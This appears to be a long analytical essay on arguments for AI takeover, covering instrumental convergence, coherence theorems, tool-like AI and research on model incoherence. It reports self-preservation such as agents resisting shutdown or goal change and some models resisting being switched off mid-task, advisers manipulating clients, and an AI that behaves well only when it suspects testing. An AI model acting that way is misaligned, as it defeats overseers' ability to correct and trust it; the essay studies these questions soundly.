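Changing goals have a similar effect. Suppose the agent expects to have new, unrelated goals by the time it reaches the second fork. By its present standards, its later self will pick between B and C at random, so the right branch is worth the average of the two. If the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average exceeds A's utility exactly half the time. The same is true with a hundred outcomes on the right. So more options are valuable only if somebody will use them for the goals the agent has now.

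An agent that didn't foresee the change would still go right, to the more powerful position, two times in three. It would do worse by its original standards than a stable agent, with an average utility of about 0.63 instead of 0.75. Changing goals are therefore not much of a safeguard if the agent doesn't foresee the change.

An agent that does foresee the change has some reason to prevent it. Gallow considers an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly end up with the first prize. The agent might also care whether its desires change, so there are three outcomes to compare, and two of them require keeping its desires. If all three have independent random values from the same range, the agent keeps its desires two times in three.

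A partly coherent agent at the fork still tends to seek power, though less strongly than a fully coherent one. If it ranked the outcomes coherently nine times out of ten and otherwise tossed a coin for each pair, it would still take the right-hand branch 65 per cent of the time.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the same assumptions in a theorem about shutdown, which Thorstad explains. Thornley assumes, among other things, that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it doesn't care about tampering with its shutdown button except for what the tampering leads to. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on to what it expects if it is switched off, it will reliably try to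 stop anyone from pressing the button. The theorem doesn't apply to the café customer who switches from tea to coffee when cocoa is on the menu, because she violates the first assumption.

### Sure losses

Some people think that advanced AI will be coherent because incoherent preferences lead to avoidable losses. Suppose an agent owns C and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It ends up with C again, three pence poorer. Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that such coherence arguments are meant to show that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would do better in at least one situation. An intelligent agent, or the people training it, would presumably want to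 avoid such losses.

Shah doesn't dispute that coherence is useful, but he argues that it implies very little about behaviour. For any system, let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* be an action, and let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the system would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system always does what scores 1, so it maximises this utility function. Even a robot that lies on the floor and twitches would be maximising a utility function of this kind. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and so doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

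Shah's objection matters a great deal for instrumental convergence because, even if a coherence argument were perfect, someone would still have to show that AI will have preferences about outcomes in the world. The agent at the fork goes right two times in three because its preferences concern where it ends up. An agent whose only preference was for turning left would be just as coherent, and it would turn left however many attractive outcomes lay to the right.

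Other critics deny that coherence arguments establish even expected utility maximisation. The AI Alignment Forum's collection *Coherence Arguments* includes Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems*. Tarsney also doubts that optimisation will eliminate every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. He refers readers to Thornley and to the philosopher Adam Bales, whose paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* examines the same idea.

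Expected utility theory requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Imagine someone who can't decide between a piano and a painting, and still can't decide when the seller offers £10 along with the piano. She isn't indifferent, because then the extra £10 would have made her choose the piano. No utility function describes her preferences, but she can still avoid a sure loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. For example, if she gives up the piano and £10 for the painting, she must not then swap the painting for the piano alone.

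Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that a system can look coherent from outside without being so. In her example, an assistant bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so the user now pays $6 for less than the original membership offered. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices, but if the bot really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

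Grace explains the difference between behaviour and what lies behind it with an example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same for now, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive away.

Grace expects the pressure towards coherence to come from the system itself, from its makers and from competition with more coherent systems. She guesses that this pressure will usually make a system more goal-directed too, because incoherence wastes effort. For example, two drivers who want to go to different places and keep swapping seats won't get far towards either one.

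But Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to make humans coherent. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to a system with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

Grace's reply seems right but incomplete, because commercial pressure toward coherence is likely to be uneven. A customer who finds a wasted dollar on the gym bill will complain, and the makers will fix the bot. But nobody will complain that the bot's preferences about the next century are circular, because nobody will notice. Commercial pressure could therefore produce systems that are very coherent about the jobs people pay for and much less coherent about everything else. That would be enough for small-scale instrumental convergence, such as an assistant that resists interruption until it finishes a task, but perhaps not for a long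 campaign to gain power.

### What random desires don't favour

Gallow grants much of what critics of coherence arguments dispute by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, who has desires and acts on them rationally. He treats her desires as a random sample of all possible ones and asks which choices she is likely to make. In a one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, he finds that she is equally likely to prefer either.

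Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices. She is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, at least if her desires follow a bell curve. In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. She is also more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later, as she does when she waits for tomorrow's prize. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better reasoning, and concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", though it contains some grains of truth.

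For instance, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology, and stopping to acquire it would delay the milk. A bias towards more choices can also work against survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible later choices, so random desires make her more likely to play it than to take the safe option, for the same reason that she waited for the later prizes.

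Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to choose either.

Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis than Gallow does because their models treat outcomes differently. Suppose an agent could acquire a fortune and then build a bridge. On Tarsney's model, the fortune leaves the bridge within reach and adds other possibilities, so a rational agent loses nothing by taking the fortune if it is free. On Gallow's model, getting rich and building the bridge is a different outcome from building it without getting rich, and the agent might care about the difference. The fortune then replaces one set of outcomes with another, and an agent with random desires could prefer either set.

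Which model fits AI better depends on whether AI will care about how it gets its results. People do, and developers try to make their systems care too. Tarsney accepts that an agent could be so averse to seeking power that no amount of it would be certain to tempt the agent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent's goals, we should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Agents with random goals might then still choose power more often than not. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he thinks their values could turn out to make them predictably uninterested in power.

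### How far an agent would go

Even agents that pursue power may stop well short of taking over, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a further assumption about the agent. A simple model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes that assumption clear.

Their toy universe consists of regions, and each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or burnt. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If humans live in a region the agent doesn't care about, and there are enough 0s elsewhere at the start, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the humans' region, or all but one. The agent does this because more energy is always useful to it, not because it is hostile to humans.

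The toy agent is dangerous because more resources always help with the goal it maximises, and because it gives the humans' region no weight. An agent that wanted only ten 1s would be just as coherent, but it could stop when it had them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that one way to avoid the danger is not to build powerful agents that maximise a utility function or come close to doing so. Their model can't be used to determine when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave like the toy agent.

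Thorstad similarly argues that an agent would accept disempowering humanity to achieve its goals only if it cared far too little about that outcome or enormously about something else. A small error would not be enough. An AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea, for example, would be misaligned but hardly a threat to civilisation. He also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. He told it that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, citing the harm. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with real power, but it illustrates how one goal can restrain another.

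Coherence would help an agent with bad goals pursue power more effectively, but it would also help an agent with scruples keep to them more reliably. Thorstad's refusal to rob banks, for example, protects the banks only because he feels the same way every day. An AI that respected human authority in most situations but not all might be more dangerous than one that respected it consistently.

How far an agent goes in seeking power also depends on how much it could gain. Tarsney observes that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every expected-utility maximiser. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The difficulty of ranking different kinds of power therefore matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost all of it. Such an agent might still hold back if seeking power had serious drawbacks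 or if it was already likely to get what it wanted.

### One agent at a time

Instrumental convergence doesn't require AI systems to share a goal. The agent at the fork, Turner and colleagues' optimal agent, and Gallow's Sia each act alone. The argument applies to each agent separately, so a thousand AI systems with different goals could each have a reason to seek power. A company or a team of AI systems could also be an agent in this sense, provided the group had goals and acted on them consistently.

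If the systems have different goals, instrumental convergence may well lead them into conflict with each other rather than a united takeover. Suppose one AI wants to calculate digits of pi and another wants to predict the weather as accurately as possible. Neither cares about the other's project, but both could use the same data centre, so each has a reason to take it and to stop the other from doing so.

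Power doesn't always bring agents into conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would go along with any suggestion. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power to decide would limit everyone else's. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

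In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades and cooperates as long as this gets it more than taking what it wants by force. Two AI systems of similar strength might therefore prefer a bargain to a fight, and that bargain might be over how to divide humans' land and energy. But the model barely covers such cases, since it includes other agents only by assuming that the main agent can already predict how they will respond.

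Rivals also reduce how much power any one system can hope to win. Tarsney argues that in a world with many strong parties, even the strongest can't expect anything like absolute power, and that trying to get it is risky and means giving up other good things. We can then predict relatively little about what each system will do from the fact that power is useful. So each of many separate AI systems could satisfy everything that Goal Pursuit assumes about an agent and still have less reason to attempt a takeover than a single dominant system would.

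## AI that works as a tool

A translation program can be very good at its job without wanting anything. It turns a Portuguese sentence into an English one, and what people then do with the translation makes no difference to how it works. If the most capable AI of the future is like this, neither takeover analogies nor instrumental convergence would seem to apply to it. Several writers expect AI to stay roughly like this, or think people should keep it that way. Their opponents reply that a tool can be dangerous without having aims, and that people will turn tools into agents anyway.

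### Services instead of a mind

The most detailed picture of such a future is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which the engineer Eric Drexler wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts with what people want AI for, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft. Each of these is a service, and different systems could provide different services. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could grow until it covered nearly every task, including AI research. AI could then improve AI faster and faster without any machine that rewrites itself in pursuit of a goal. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services.

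He uses translation to argue that a system can have broad knowledge without ambition. A perfect translator would have to understand law, chemistry, sport and people's motives, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it smarter wouldn't give it one.

Bostrom used the orthogonality thesis to argue that a superintelligence might care only about the decimals of pi. Drexler uses the same thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a superintelligence could also have the goal of finishing one small job. If it had a minute to do that job, gathering resources would only waste time.

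However, a goal can sound small without being bounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that a system could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Asking for a good move within three minutes on one computer is much safer, because it limits the time and resources as well as the subject, and Drexler's argument depends on all three limits.

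He also expects developers to keep systems narrow, because abilities that a job doesn't need cost money to train and run. So far this forecast has been wrong, since the leading AI products of 2026 are general-purpose models that can each translate a letter, write software and plan a holiday. Still, each request to such a model can be a bounded task, so the failure of the forecast doesn't by itself support the premise of a single agent with one long-term goal.

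Drexler accepts that something like Bostrom's instrumental goals would appear in a world of AI services. Self-driving cars avoid crashes, customers keep useful software running, and competition improves technology. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for the way a plant grows towards light. He says that treating them as the will of a superintelligent agent is like attributing a will to the economy. The comparison seems right, since what firms and customers do explains everything that happens.

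### A mind-shaped slot

Drexler also makes an early version of the charge that AI takeover arguments share an unstated conception of AI. In his view, rational-agent models put intelligence in an "implicitly anthropomorphic frame" because they began as idealised descriptions of how people make decisions. Theorists have removed human values and limitations from these models but kept the role of a mind that decides what to do, which they assume AI will fill. Bostrom had warned readers not to imagine AI as human-like and asked them to consider how many kinds of mind are possible. Drexler answers that minds of every kind make up only a small part of the space of intelligent systems.

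He thinks that writers on AI often make biological assumptions without noticing. They assume that AI systems will exist as individuals, learn from their own experience, develop by changing themselves, exist continuously, and pursue goals in the world. These assumptions are true of a gorilla but needn't be true of a translation service, which learns from text that engineers collected elsewhere, runs when somebody sends it a sentence, and improves when the company installs a new version.

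His main target is the rational agent that instrumental convergence assumes, but the list of biological assumptions fits the second-species argument even better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor connect the two more directly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They complain that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species". The first work they cite for this is Bostrom's 2012 paper, which gives the standard statement of instrumental convergence. They evidently think both arguments rest on the same picture of AI.

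A theory of rational choice that began with people might still describe a machine that searches for the best way to reach an outcome. Mathematicians developed probability theory to analyse gambling, and it also works for radioactive atoms. But Drexler's charge does mean that anyone who forecasts that AI will be an agent has to give a reason instead of presuming it. He grants that others have argued persuasively that AI development could drift towards mind-like systems, by design or by accident, but he disputes how many of the possible starting points lead there.

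### Card catalogues and power stations

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare the large models people already use to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat compresses what thousands of growers and buyers know into one number, and loses most of the detail. A large model also loses detail when it compresses an enormous body of text and pictures, and it can rearrange what it has compressed. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. People see an agent in the chatbot because they are used to receiving information through characters in stories, such as Peter Rabbit.

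If large models are a new way of learning from other people's experience, they belong on the human side of the comparison with gorillas, alongside libraries, and are not a second species. Farrell and colleagues write that the ability to learn from others' experience is arguably the secret of human evolutionary success, which is close to the view that humans dominate other species through culture.

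Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't one day have the abilities of an intelligent agent, such as revising its picture of the world and designing new goals. But they argue that large models are no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues are, and that making the models larger won't change this.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what a model is to what people can do with it. A model that predicts text can write a command. If another program carries out the command, shows the model the result and prompts it for another, the two together can act on the world and adjust to what happens. Suppose such a system tries to repair some software, the repair fails a test, and it tries a different repair. An observer will best predict its next move by assuming that it is trying to get the software to pass. By List's standard, that is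 a reason to count the system, unlike a card catalogue, as an agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on what AI is made of. They call it normal in the way electricity and the internet are normal, and mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They view AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as supervising AI becomes a growing share of people's work. They don't claim to know what comes after that. Their forecast could be right even if AI systems pursued goals, because people can control something that has aims of its own, as a farmer controls a sheepdog.

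In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects. AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

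Taking over the world would be a very long, open-ended task, so this gap would make takeover harder if it lasted. But the tests measure the agents' competence, not whether they have goals. An agent can fail at a goal it is pursuing, just as a student can try to write a good paper and produce a bad one. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

### Plans that are dangerous whoever makes them

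A tool that only answers questions could still do great harm if the answer is a plan and somebody carries it out. Rob Bensinger argues this in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover. He thinks the danger lies in any series of actions that can push the world into a state that is very hard to reach, and that people are wrong to trace it to something murky about agents.

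Bensinger's example is a plan to invent fast whole-brain emulation, the running of a copy of a human brain on a computer. If we drew such a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knew only that it would succeed, he thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The project would require knowledge and technology that also make many other dangerous things possible. It would be more likely to succeed if the plan included gathering resources and eliminating threats. People would count as both, as they did for Bostrom's pi calculator. They would be a threat because, for example, they might build a rival AI with a different plan.

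This account doesn't require an AI that craves power or hates anyone. A navigation app will send a thousand cars past people's homes on a quiet street if that street is on the fastest route. Zack Davis, who defends a similar view, calls instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology".

Bensinger needs a second premise to reach a conclusion about real AI. He claims that current machine learning will produce systems more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he concedes in a note that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that people trust plans because most are too weak to do much damage, or because human brains made them, and he expects neither reason to apply to advanced AI.

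Alex Turner, who led the work on optimal policies and power, replies in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that Bensinger and Davis conflate two claims. The first is instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals. The second, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is Bensinger's claim that most plans that achieve one given, very hard goal are dangerous.

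Neither claim predicts what an AI will do, Turner argues, unless we add an assumption about how it selects a plan. By "AI psychology" he means anything that affects the selection, so even a program without feelings or desires has one. People who say the danger is in the task itself are assuming a rule like this:

selected plan = the plan *p* with the highest SuccessProbability(*p*)

Another rule is to select the most promising plan among the safe ones. If the best plan overall had a 90 per cent chance of success and the best safe plan had 70 per cent, this rule would lower the chance of success by 20 percentage points. This loss is called the alignment tax. Its size depends on the world, but the AI incurs it only if the selection process favours safe plans. Drawing plans at random, weighted by length, is also a selection process, and it is not obviously a guide to what a trained system would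 do.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 plans would achieve a goal and 990 of them are dangerous. A plan drawn at random will be dangerous 99 per cent of the time. If the system first screens out 99 per cent of the dangerous plans and none of the safe ones, about ten of each remain, so a random draw is still dangerous about half the time. Turner is right that the selection process makes an enormous difference, but the number of dangerous plans also matters because it determines how good the screening has to be.

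A commenter on Turner's post makes a related point about two containers of gas with a sliding door between them. Nobody who closes the door will trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that uneven. This is still a good explanation even though a machine that tracked the particles and moved the door quickly enough could do it. The commenter leaves open whether the scarcity of safe plans would explain an AI disaster equally well. Turner replies that it would still be wrong to blame the set of plans rather than the way of selecting from it. He allows that someone might defend the weaker claim that training AI hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans.

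The weaker claim is enough to make a planning tool worrying. Drexler's proposal for an engineering service can be read as an answer to it, since it concerns how plans are selected. One component would turn the client's wishes into a specification, others would generate designs, test them in simulation and score them, and the client would review the options along the way. Models trained to predict human disapproval would discard bad ideas early. If a plan for building an aircraft wing involved seizing a power station, the client would have to approve it. This should work well when people can understand the plan, but a plan for whole-brain emulation might have millions of steps, and reviewers could approve every one without noticing their combined effect.

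An AI's plan can cause a disaster without leading to a takeover. If a laboratory follows an AI's recipe and accidentally releases a plague, many people may die, but no AI has gained control of anything. The plan leads to a takeover only if it leaves AI systems in lasting control, for instance because one of its steps is to build an agent that gathers resources.

### From tools to agents

People may turn AI tools into agents that act on their own. If a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and it can only answer questions, she has to paste its suggestion into her program, run the tests, copy the error message back and ask again. If she lets it edit the files and run the tests itself, she can do something else in the meantime. It may also do better work, because it can decide which file to look at next. Her competitors have the same reasons to let their models act, and a firm that requires a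 human at every step will often be slower than one that doesn't.

Drexler accepts part of this argument. He expects people to give AI direct control where speed decides who wins, as in missile guidance or financial trading, but he thinks strategy is different. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose from a short list in a moment. Letting the system make the choice as well would add a great deal of risk for little benefit, so he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

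That is plausible for a president choosing among five options, but less so for a manager with five hundred decisions to make before the evening. Most of what organisations do falls somewhere between steering a missile and setting national strategy. A manager who approves every suggestion without reading it keeps her formal authority but no longer makes the decisions.

Drexler also argues that services could provide everything of value that an all-purpose agent would offer. Yet he thinks somebody will probably build such an agent unless others prevent it, because so many people want to. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

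By late 2026, developers widely deployed models as agents, alone or in large teams, and these often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Drexler's model can include such agents, because he counts agents with stable, limited tasks as one kind of service. A coding agent pursues an outcome for hours and changes its approach when something fails, but a user chose the outcome, and the agent stops when the job is done. Commercial pressure needn't push AI much further toward goal-directed agency, because customers may be satisfied with what Grace calls weak pseudo-agents.

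Users can also supply goals that have no natural end. Drexler imagines a system with full internet access and the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. A careless instruction to a capable system would be enough to create an agent with dangerous ambitions, even if its owner never meant to.

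### What each argument loses

If AI has no aims, the second-species argument fails because it depends on the claim that AI will want things that conflict with what humans want. The version with many AI systems fails too, because a million systems without aims have no more use for land than one does. People could still lose land or work to other people with better tools, as gorillas lost forest to loggers with chainsaws, but that would not be a takeover by AI.

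The argument partly applies to AI agents that carry out long tasks. A trading agent and a pensioner, for example, can compete for the same money. But as long as the agent's owner keeps what it earns, the pensioner is losing to another person. For humans to end up like gorillas, the agents would have to use their gains for purposes that no human controlled.

The conquest comparison requires more than tool-like AI. Such AI corresponds to Cortés's equipment, which would probably not have conquered Mexico alone. Whether Kokotajlo's AI advisers could become rulers depends on what kind of advisers they are.

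Suppose a client will gain 10 by following plan A, 8 by following plan B, and nothing by ignoring the advice. The client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting A and a 90 per cent chance of accepting B. If developers optimise an adviser for results, it should recommend B, because the expected gain is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for A. It would score even higher by recommending A and exaggerating its merits until the client was certain to agree. Drexler suggests optimising advisers for how well their advice works if the client accepts it. Such an adviser would recommend A and gain nothing by exaggerating, because the chance of acceptance doesn't affect its score. He warns that competition may still favour manipulative advisers, because appealing advice is easier to sell.

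Even a manipulative AI adviser is unlike Cortés if it manipulates people only to help its client win. To end up ruling, it would need an aim that its client's victory didn't satisfy. A tool has no such aim, and neither does an agent that stops once its client has won.

Instrumental convergence is the argument least weakened if AI works as a tool. Power would still be useful for many goals, but pure tools wouldn't pursue it. The dangerous-plans argument gives some reason to worry even about tools that pursue nothing, but it doesn't support the analogies, which are about parties that wanted things. Once people turn tools into agents, they have goals for as long as their tasks last. That was enough for some models to resist being switched off before they had finished a list of maths problems.

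The amount of power such an agent has reason to seek depends on its task. An agent given an afternoon to fix a bug has a reason to keep running until the evening, but hardly any reason to acquire a data centre. An agent told to keep a company profitable for ten years has a reason to secure money, computing power and its own survival. Short tasks therefore lend little support to what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but customers have good reasons to pay for agents that can do longer ones.

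## AI that pursues goals inconsistently

An AI agent can have goals and still pursue them badly. It might start tidying a company's files, then lose track and delete half of them. Or it might guard a customer's savings one day and gamble with them the next. Such a system would differ from both a tool and the patient planner that people tend to imagine when they worry about takeover. Some researchers expect advanced AI to behave this way, and one group has tried to measure whether AI is developing in that direction.

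### The hot mess theory

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less coherently it tends to behave. In his view, people who fear a misaligned superintelligence assume that it will also be "supercoherent", meaning it will stick to its goals far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because humans are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they constantly undermine their own plans.

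He tested the idea by surveying scientists he knew. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

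Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot study. The rankers mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently from one another. He also suggested that people might mistake complicated aims for incoherent ones. A crow's reasons for acting are harder to guess than a sea anemone's, but they may be just as consistent. The rankers had to judge how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour. That wording favours simple things such as thermostats over anything that has many goals, even if it always balances them the same way.

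### Splitting errors into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-authored, reports the survey again and adds experiments on AI models. The experiments tested whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways.

Statisticians have a standard method for separating the two. If a darts player's throws all land to the left of the bullseye, the error is mostly bias. If they scatter in every direction around it, the error is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues apply this to repeated attempts at one task:

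Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, as it might if it were pursuing a wrong goal. A score of 1 means its mistakes follow no consistent pattern. Hägele and colleagues compare this second kind of failure to industrial accidents.

Hägele and colleagues normally collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's freely downloadable Qwen3 models. All date from 2025, and much more capable models had replaced them by late 2026. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software problems, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to one question about disconnection in almost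 every sample, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that, on every task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. One critic has replied that this may reflect the questions more than the models, because a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one.

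Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was very noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate each step of a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over a long series of steps.

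### How a reliable model can score as incoherent

Oddly, when a single automatic test checks a model's work on a software task, the incoherence score equals the success rate. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts to fix a program, and a fraction *p* of them pass the test. The method gives an error of 1 − *p*, a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The incoherence score is the variance divided by the error, which is *p*.

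| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

A model that passes 27 times out of 30 has the same variance, 0.09, as one that passes 3 times. But the first model's incoherence score is nine times as high, because the score divides variance by error and the first model makes one-ninth as many errors.

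Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found the same problem in the multiple-choice version. They scored made-up sets of answers with Hägele and colleagues' own code. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125.

This could make larger models look less coherent than smaller ones. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to each of ten hard questions, and answers ten easier ones correctly 24 times in 30. A larger model always gets the hard questions right and answers the easier ones correctly 27 times in 30. The larger model strays from its usual answer half as often, yet its score is about 1 and the small model's is about 0.17, because the small model's consistent mistakes lower its score. When Graham and colleagues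 measured consistency on the hardest general-knowledge questions in the same data in four other ways, such as how often two answers to one question disagree, the largest model in all three families was more consistent than the smallest.

The finding about length holds up better against this criticism. The models were less accurate on questions that took longer reasoning. Lower accuracy should, if anything, make errors look more consistent by this measure, but the errors on these questions looked less consistent.

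### The dispute over what it means

Even if the measure worked perfectly, it might reveal little about goals. A burglar who tries a different window every night behaves unpredictably but wants the same thing each time. Someone who always misspells "necessary" in the same way is highly consistent and has no hidden agenda. One forum commenter pointed out that even ideal play can look incoherent, since the best strategy in some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, is to choose at random.

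A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that Hägele and colleagues gave a technical quantity the name of something people already cared about, then drew conclusions about the familiar thing. By their measure, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent, although it almost never went wrong. The post also disputes the experiment with the imitation program, arguing that a small model that ends up in the wrong place may be unable to reach the right one rather than aiming for a different one.

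Hägele and colleagues also argued that we should expect incoherence, because systems that act as optimisers of a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. The post replies that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet developers built those and are now working hard to build systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods.

One of the researchers behind the experiments accepted part of this criticism in the comments, writing that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". The blog post by Hägele and colleagues originally said that "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". It now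 makes the narrower claim that larger models' errors will not necessarily be more coherent, and describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherent errors as inconsistent.

The authors defended the paper on other points. One of them replied that developers put enormous effort into reducing the total number of errors but hardly any into changing the mix of bias and variance. The experiments are about the failures that remain. He also rejected the criticism that the method excludes the possibility of an AI that schemes in secret, because such an AI would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want, which would count as bias.

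That is true only if the test gives the scheming AI a reason to act on its aims. An AI that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would get the right answers, and its rare slips would look random. So the experiments can't rule out a hidden goal, and they give only weak evidence about how consistently a future AI would pursue one.

Hägele and colleagues concede that a model trained on a badly chosen objective would do the wrong thing more consistently as it improves. They expect its random errors to shrink while the error in the objective remains.

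### Newer models and stable preferences

A later test by Graham and colleagues in 2026 comes closer to measuring what most people mean by coherence. They asked each model 175 short questions, 20 times each. Another model then sorted the answers to each question, putting two answers in different groups only if no single agent could sincerely hold both, so differences in wording didn't count. They chose questions that were hard to misread and that a model was unlikely to be indifferent about, such as whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet, or what the model would do if it could copy itself out of its developers' control.

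A model that splits evenly between two incompatible positions on every question has an average of two effective positions. The 16 mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. Each gave 20 compatible answers to between 71 and 94 per cent of the questions.

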